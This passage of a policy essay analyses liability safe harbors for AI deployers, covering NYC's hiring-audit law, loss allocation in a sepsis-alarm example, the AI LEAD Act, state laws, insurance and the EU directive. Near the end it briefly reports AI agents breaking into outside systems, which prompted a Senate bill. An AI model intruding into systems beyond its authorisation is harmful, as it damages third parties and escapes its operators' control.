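*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found 116 audits published by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many were poor tests. About 16% of the audit reports used invented test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. The law requires an audit every year, but the researchers found only 13 follow-up reports from 2024 for the 25 reports from 2023.

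Just over half of the published audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, but they counted individual ratios, whereas an audit with 30 ratios is included in the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

A more basic problem is that the city lets an employer rely on data pooled from several customers of the same software vendor, provided the pool includes its own data. Suppose one employer's version of a tool selects 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67, while another employer's version selects 50% and 65%. If each employer receives 1,000 applications from each group, the pooled rates are 55% and 52.5%, and both employers can post a near-parity ratio of 0.95.

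Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, showed with real applicants that an overall selection ratio can hide lower ratios in individual jobs. They obtained about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all 156 employers, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When they examined each job separately, 10.6% of the jobs with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, even though the vendor had tried to remove bias from each of its models. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those jobs.

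The data cover hiring from December 2018 to December 2022, before the law took effect, so they cannot show what it changed. But they show how an employer could comply with the city's rules and still miss a serious fault in its own hiring, much as a hospital could by relying on pooled results for a sepsis alarm.

#### Enforcement

Applicants cannot sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Commissioner Mayuga told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The department had not received many complaints and took an "education-first approach".

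The New York State Comptroller published an audit of this enforcement in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, which may be one reason it received so few complaints.

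The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. It agreed to get more technical help and to check that companies repeat their audits every year. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it is hard to know what such evidence would look like under a law like this one.

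The department has since become tougher in other fields. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* describes a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties over illegal placement fees and a settlement of more than $5 million over delivery workers' pay. But in August 2026, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still described enforcement of the hiring law as quiet and mentioned no fines under it. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

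#### Would a safe harbor have helped?

Supporters of safe harbors can fairly cite New York City's Local Law 144. The city asked employers to publish numbers that could be used against them and offered nothing in return, and few published anything. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body had offered a safe harbor for audits done under a local law. A safe harbor would have removed one good reason for employers to keep a bad result private.

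A safe harbor would not have made the audits any better. Employers argue that a rule's duties do not cover them, and they would argue that they qualified for immunity if the same rule offered it. In New York, they could have made that argument with an audit based on random numbers or mostly on other companies' applicants. Either way, the outcome depends on whether someone can check the employer's account and has a reason to do so.

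Connecticut will take a middle approach from October 2027, when SB 5 will allow courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, but using an automated tool will not in itself be a defense. An employer that tested properly can get credit for it, and the applicant's lawyers can attack a bad test. Applicants will need lawyers who do this, given what Krieger and colleagues found about uncritical judges.

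None of the New York studies can show whether the law reduced discrimination. Employers chose which audits to publish, nobody has comparable figures for the same tools before July 2023, and the studies do not compare New York with a similar city that has no such law.

### The paper-compliance objection and the reply

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec made the general case against rewarding documented care in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). In several areas of American law, an organization faces less liability if it has an internal compliance program. Krawiec found little evidence that these programs prevent misconduct. Courts and regulators struggle to tell a working program from a cosmetic one, so a company has reason to buy the cheapest program that looks convincing. The law also leaves the details open, and the lawyers, consultants and compliance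 staff who fill them in benefit from more procedures whether or not the procedures work. Society then bears the expense of useless programs and the harm from misconduct that a weaker threat of liability no longer deters.

The harassment research fits this objection well, since the most common program was the least effective and judges still gave employers credit for it. Her point about deterrence also fits the device data, in which injuries fell after manufacturers lost a legal defense. The New York evidence fits less well, because employers there produced cosmetic audits without any promise of reduced liability. A weak, unenforced standard can therefore lead to paper compliance even without a safe harbor.

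One reply is that filling in forms can teach an organization how to test. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that Local Law 144 had this effect. Some clients had never collected data on race or sex and believed that their tools therefore could not be biased. An employer with this belief has to confront it when filling in a table with a row for each group. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, from insisting that they must have sent the wrong data to accepting the result. Some clients who had been reluctant to share data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. Another auditor found that a written account of an AI system helped ordinary staff see that they could have a say in how their company used it.

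These auditors sell such services and were describing their own clients, so they had an incentive to see progress. Their clients had also agreed to an audit when most employers had not, so they are a poor guide to what more reluctant employers would learn. Still, the account is plausible and matches what happened at hospitals, where more testing accompanied more experience with predictive models. A hospital that has to report its alarm's results by patient group will at least learn whether its data team can produce them.

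Documents can also expose neglect. Boca Raton lost its case partly because it could not show that its harassment policy had reached the lifeguards. In New York, the Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems because those companies had posted something to check, while companies that posted nothing escaped attention. But the department had looked at the same 32 companies and found one problem, because it did not read the same available documents carefully enough.

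To find out how much protection changes testing, researchers would need to compare similar organizations under different rules, ideally assigned at random. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. At randomly chosen industrial plants, auditors were assigned to the plant, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants went on to pollute less. A state could run a similar trial with AI deployers. Randomizing which patients may sue would be much harder to justify, but the state could randomly offer some hospitals relief from its own fines on strict terms and others on lenient terms, then test all their alarms itself.

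## Who bears the loss when the deployer is protected

If a safe harbor releases the hospital from liability, the cost of the sepsis patient's lost leg falls on the developer, an insurer or the patient herself. Whoever expects to pay has the best reason to look for the fault beforehand.

### One injury under four arrangements

Suppose the patient's loss is $1,000,000, and a jury would put 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the hospital. State law makes each defendant pay only for its own share. If the hospital is protected, the developer still pays only $600,000, and the patient bears the other $400,000. The hospital would have earned that protection by completing a checklist, which did not stop the alarm from missing dialysis patients.

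| Arrangement | Developer pays | Hospital pays | Patient bears | Patient bears if the developer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both liable | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Only the developer protected | $0 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Only the hospital protected | $600,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both protected | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Some states instead apply joint and several liability, which lets the patient collect the whole judgment from either defendant. In some of these states, the parties still liable must also cover an immune party's share. The patient then recovers the full judgment as long as one solvent defendant remains, and protecting the hospital raises the amount the developer owes from $600,000 to $1,000,000.

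At the start of the year, the chance of this injury was 20%. The hospital could find the fault and add an effective manual check for $50,000. Doing the same would cost the developer $150,000, because it would first have to get the hospital's records.

If both are liable, the hospital has $80,000 at stake (20% of $400,000) and runs the test. It also runs the test if only the developer is protected, although with a 20% share of the fault it would have just $40,000 at stake and would skip it. If both are protected, neither has a legal reason to test.

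Protecting only the hospital shifts testing to the developer if the developer's liability rises as a result. Supporters of a deployer safe harbor can argue that this shift will happen and that it puts testing with the party that knows the model best. Where each defendant pays only its own share, however, the developer's stake stays at $120,000 and the patient bears the hospital's $400,000 share. Where the developer has to pay the whole judgment, its stake rises to $200,000, which is enough to justify even the expensive test.

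In either case the developer would do better to pay the hospital $60,000 to run the $50,000 test, perhaps through a discount on the license. This is plausible in theory, but it requires the developer to suspect that this hospital's patients are unusual and to trust a hospital that is immune from liability to test properly.

Protecting hospitals does the least damage when every customer shares the same fault, because the developer has a stronger incentive than the hospitals to fix it and better tools for doing so. If the alarm fails in the same way at 50 hospitals, a developer that pays only its own share of the losses still stands to lose $6,000,000 a year, so it will spend $1,000,000 on a fix.

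This assumes that the developer can pay and that patients can win. A start-up with $200,000 and no insurance can't lose more than that, so it has $40,000 at stake in this injury and won't even pay for the hospital's test. A rich developer that faces the whole judgment has the same $40,000 at stake if patients win only a fifth of their suits over the alarm's design. Suits over software design have been hard to win.

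### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It is the main federal bill that would let some deployers out of a lawsuit, though both senators want more liability for AI. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue.

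Under the bill, an injured person could sue the developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The definition of design includes training, testing and auditing, so a court could examine how well the developer had tested the system. Compliance with a safety regulation would count in the developer's favor but would not decide the case.

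Deployers get different treatment, under three rules:

- A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or intentionally misuses it contrary to its intended use and thereby causes the harm.
- If neither applies, the court must dismiss the deployer when it asks, provided the developer is in the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay any likely judgment.
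- If the developer is not in the case because it is insolvent or out of reach, the court can hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer.

The hospital's evaluation of the alarm doesn't determine any of these outcomes. If the developer is solvent, a hospital that tested the alarm on 20,000 admissions and one that never tested it would both be dismissed from the suit. If the developer is bankrupt, both would take on its liability, and the careful hospital could be strictly liable for a defect that none of its own tests could have found.

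#### What the hospital would check instead

The hospital would have a strong reason to investigate the developer's finances. If it would otherwise owe nothing, its expected loss from the $1,000,000 injury is $200,000 multiplied by the chance that the developer can't pay. At a 10% chance of insolvency, that is $20,000, too little to justify a $50,000 test. The test is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 25%. A hospital could therefore respond to the Act by buying from large companies and asking small ones for proof of insurance. This would make patients more likely to be compensated, but it wouldn't detect the dialysis fault.

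The bill partly addresses the problem by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits, but this doesn't guarantee that the developer can pay a judgment. A deployer held liable in a developer's place can seek indemnification from the developer, but that right is worth very little if the developer is bankrupt.

Durbin and Hawley explain in their summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that it would also cover earlier conduct if the suit is filed after enactment. A hospital could be held liable in place of a company that failed two years before the law passed. Incentives can't change past conduct, so this provision can only compensate for harm.

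#### Modification, misuse and knowledge

A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer did not authorize or reasonably anticipate and that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use. Retraining Epic's second sepsis model on local records would not count, because Epic designed the model to be retrained that way. Changes that solely reduce a risk don't count either, so a hospital could add a manual check for dialysis patients without making a substantial modification. This exemption is less certain for a hospital that rewrites the alarm's code to lower its threshold for those patients. The lower threshold catches more sepsis but creates more false alerts, so a lawyer could argue that the change doesn't "solely" reduce risk.

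Hospitals that build their own agents have more reason to worry, because the bill defines anyone who designs an AI system for their own commercial use as a developer and makes developers strictly liable. Under the RISE Act, being a developer might have given these hospitals immunity.

Testing can make a hospital's use of an alarm look like intentional misuse. Suppose the manual excludes dialysis patients. A hospital that confirms the problem in its own data and keeps using the alarm on them looks like an intentional misuser, while one that never read the manual can say it didn't intend any misuse. If the manual covers all adult inpatients, using the alarm on dialysis patients is an intended use and can't be misuse, whatever the hospital has learned. The developer writes the manual, so it has a reason to define the intended uses narrowly.

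#### The suit that probably survives

The dismissal rule seems to cover only a "liability action", which the bill defines as a suit under its own federal cause of action. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states keep stronger protections. The patient could therefore probably still sue the hospital in state court for negligently failing to test, and the hospital's evaluation would matter there as much as it does now.

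A hospital would argue that such a suit conflicts with the dismissal rule. If judges agreed, the Act would make careless deployers nearly immune whenever the developer was solvent, which its sponsors do not want. Adding one sentence to preserve state negligence claims against deployers would settle the question.

The provision on joint fault also needs work. When both companies contributed, each "may be held jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its conduct caused. But joint and several liability normally means that each company can be made to pay for the whole harm, not just a portion. In the patient's case, $600,000 could depend on which of these two meanings a judge adopts.

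Like the RISE Act, the bill is about to lapse. Durbin is retiring in January, so a new version will need a new Democratic sponsor.

### Contracts that move the loss

The statute determines whom the patient can sue. Who ends up paying then depends on the contract between the developer and the hospital, in which she has no say.

Software vendors have long used contracts to shift losses to hospitals. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in *JAMA* how "hold harmless" clauses left vendors of health record systems with almost no liability, even when clinicians had followed the vendor's instructions. The vendors reasoned, much as drug makers do, that trained clinicians should catch the errors.

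A cap on damages limits what the hospital can recover from the developer. If the alarm costs the hospital $150,000 a year and the contract sets the cap at one year's fees, the hospital can recover at most $150,000 of whatever it had to pay because of the developer's mistake. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract. But if the hospital has promised to indemnify the developer, the hospital would bear the loss even if she sued the developer instead. If she won $600,000 from the developer, the hospital would have to reimburse it.

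Such an indemnity gives the hospital a reason to test, since it now has the full $1,000,000 at stake. It also removes the developer's reason to test, including for the shared faults that only the developer can fix. Once all 50 customers have signed, the developer no longer has $6,000,000 at stake, and no single hospital will pay for a better model.

The AI LEAD Act would ban contract terms between a developer and a deployer that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit the developer's liability, and courts could not enforce such terms. The ban plainly covers a waiver and probably covers a very low cap on liability. It is less clear whether it covers an indemnity from the hospital, because the developer would stay fully liable to the patient and the hospital would reimburse it. The bill's sponsors could fix this by naming indemnities in the text.

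#### Colorado's new law

Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI statute, covers AI that materially influences important decisions about people. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's summary, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, it requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer and voids any contract term that indemnifies a party for its own violations. It largely exempts hospitals, except for matters such as hiring, so a Denver employer illustrates the law better than a hospital does.

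Suppose the employer's screening software breaks the law, creating $500,000 in liability, and a court puts 70% of the fault on the vendor. The vendor pays $350,000 and the employer $150,000. If the employer had indemnified the vendor, the employer would have paid all $500,000, and a biased model would have cost the vendor nothing. A ban on such indemnities keeps some of the loss on each company, which is sensible when each can find flaws that the other can't.

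The ban also stops an employer from getting the vendor to promise to pay, even when both agree that the vendor should. And if the fault is divided and the vendor has gone bankrupt, the victim can't collect the vendor's $350,000 share from the employer.

Vendors will also still be able to shift losses, because a developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or contracted for. A vendor could sell software "for ranking applicants" and owe nothing when the employer uses it for promotions. Shook, Hardy & Bacon therefore advises companies to define the uses clearly in their contracts. An employer that reads these terms will at least learn which uses the vendor isn't liable for.

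The new law drops the impact assessments and risk management programs for deployers, who only have to keep records showing that they comply with the remaining requirements, mostly notices and human review. Colorado has therefore kept some liability on deployers but no longer requires them to test.

### What insurers can ask for

Insurance could make a hospital test even when no law requires it. With both companies liable, the hospital's expected cost from the dialysis fault is $80,000 a year, and an insurer that covers it must charge at least that much. If a $50,000 evaluation removes the risk, the insurer can take $65,000 off the premium, and the hospital and the insurer are both better off. An insurer that handles claims from many hospitals may know about the dialysis problem before any one of them does.

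So far, insurers have mostly not done this. Trout and colleagues find that most of the risk from AI agents sits in "silent coverage", meaning ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that insurers wrote and priced without considering AI. They cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market considered their customers' AI risk management adequate, which gives those underwriters little reason to ask for test results. In another survey, however, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

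Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard forms for much of the US industry, released optional generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors and professional services, which applies to any use of AI. The Verisk wording probably wouldn't apply to a sepsis alarm that produces a risk score, but an absolute exclusion in a hospital's professional policy would.

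An insurance exclusion has mixed effects on testing. A large hospital that has to pay for an injury has more reason to prevent it than an insured one. A small clinic might go bankrupt instead, leaving the patient without compensation, and a clinic in that position wouldn't have spent much on prevention. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. But this exclusion would leave deployers uninsured for the faults they can do least about.

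A few companies sell dedicated AI insurance. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a product through Lloyd's in 2025 that can pay when a model does much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The insurer has a direct interest in good testing because a sloppy initial assessment would cost it money, whereas a hospital committee reading a vendor's report has no comparable stake.

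Trout and colleagues want this approach to spread. Past claims are a poor guide to AI agents because the technology changes so fast. They therefore propose that insurers set prices using scores from performance evaluations. Insurers would also require regular red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and could demand a structured technical report before settling a large claim. Several of the contributors work for insurers, and the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, so their optimism about it is unsurprising. But the proposal has good precedents: insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with electrical hazards, and a project that pooled malpractice claims helped to reduce deaths sharply.

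Trout and colleagues' proposal needs deployers to be liable for something, so they warn against blanket immunity in exchange for certification. If the hospital were immune, its insurer would pay nothing when the alarm missed a dialysis patient. Testing would not save the insurer $80,000, so the insurer would have no reason to offer a discount for it. Full immunity would therefore remove the insurer's scrutiny as well as the court's. A partial safe harbor, such as a cap on damages, would preserve some of the insurer's scrutiny.

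### Proposals that would widen liability

The debate in Washington has moved toward making AI companies pay more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefer lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that little precedent settles whether the developer or the business using an AI agent should pay for the damage it causes. This uncertainty could lead deployers to lobby for a safe harbor.

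Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. The week before the draft's release, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged the Senate to adopt strict liability for developers. A rule like this fits well with a modest safe harbor for deployers, since a patient who loses part of her claim against the hospital would have an easier one against the developer. However, the developer would still be liable for local faults that it can't easily see.

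Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as holding AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill is about hacking, so it would cover a hospital whose scheduling agent broke into an insurer's network but not a hospital whose alarm missed sepsis. Because recklessness depends on what a deployer knew, the bill would also give deployers a reason not to test their agents.

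In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the nearly 300-page Trump America AI Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would hold deployers liable as developers for substantial modification or intentional misuse, and courts would not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. These rules match the AI LEAD Act's, so they raise the same questions about testing. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft two days after releasing it.

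Congress has little time left for any of these before January, when Democrats take control of both houses. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) lists company liability and independent testing of advanced systems among their plans.

#### Vermont's policy for a presumption

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026), as introduced, would apply rules much like the AI LEAD Act's to high-impact and generative AI. It also contains a safe harbor for each side, and they make an odd pair. In a products liability suit, a court would presume that the system was not defective if the developer had:

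- tested, validated and audited it in line with industry best practice, with documents to show for it
- reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible
- disclosed the remaining risks to deployers and consumers
- kept a data sheet that includes the results of red teaming

A deployer would get the same presumption if it had "designed and implemented" a risk management policy. The policy must name the people and processes for identifying and reducing risks, suit the deployer's size and the system's uses, match industry best practice, and be available to employees. The bill doesn't explicitly require anyone to test the system. A court could interpret "implemented" or "best practices" to require testing, but a hospital with a well-written policy would have a decent argument that it qualified as soon as it posted the policy, even if it hadn't tested the system.

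The presumption is also misdirected, because a hospital's policy may be evidence that the hospital was careful but has no bearing on whether the developer's alarm is defective. Vermont's legislators ask developers for red-teaming results. They could likewise ask deployers for results on their own patients, and presume that those who provide them took reasonable care.

The harm would be limited, because the bill does not change ordinary negligence claims. It also reduces the damages a deployer owes by the developer's share of the responsibility, if the deployer can prove that share. A hospital with good test records could prove it much more easily, so this small clause may give deployers more reason to test than the safe harbor does.

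### The European alternative

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers are strictly liable for injuries from defective products. American courts are still deciding whether software is a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and member states have to write it into national law.

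If a European patient sues the alarm's developer and the case is too technical for her to prove a defect, the court can presume one once she shows that it is likely. The court can also order the developer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. The directive bars the developer from using its contract with the hospital to limit what it owes the patient.

A hospital that only uses the alarm is not liable under the directive, though it can still be liable under national negligence law. It becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the alarm outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Where product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, a change qualifies if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and if it also creates a new hazard or increases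 the risk.

This test encourages diligence more than the AI LEAD Act's version does, because it depends partly on how the change affected the risk. A hospital that wants to retune the alarm has to measure the result to know whether it counts as the manufacturer. It can also avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product its change didn't affect, and good records from before and after the change would help prove this. But careful testing is no defense once the hospital counts as the manufacturer of a part that turns out to be defective.

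The two systems also differ when the developer is out of reach. The AI LEAD Act would make the hospital liable instead. Under the directive, the patient turns to the importer, the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU or, if there is neither, the company that warehoused and shipped the product. A distributor can be liable if it fails to name one of these, or its own supplier, within a month. These companies are at least in the business of selling the product and can refuse to work with a vendor that has no assets. If all of them are insolvent, member states may compensate victims from a fund but don't have to create one.
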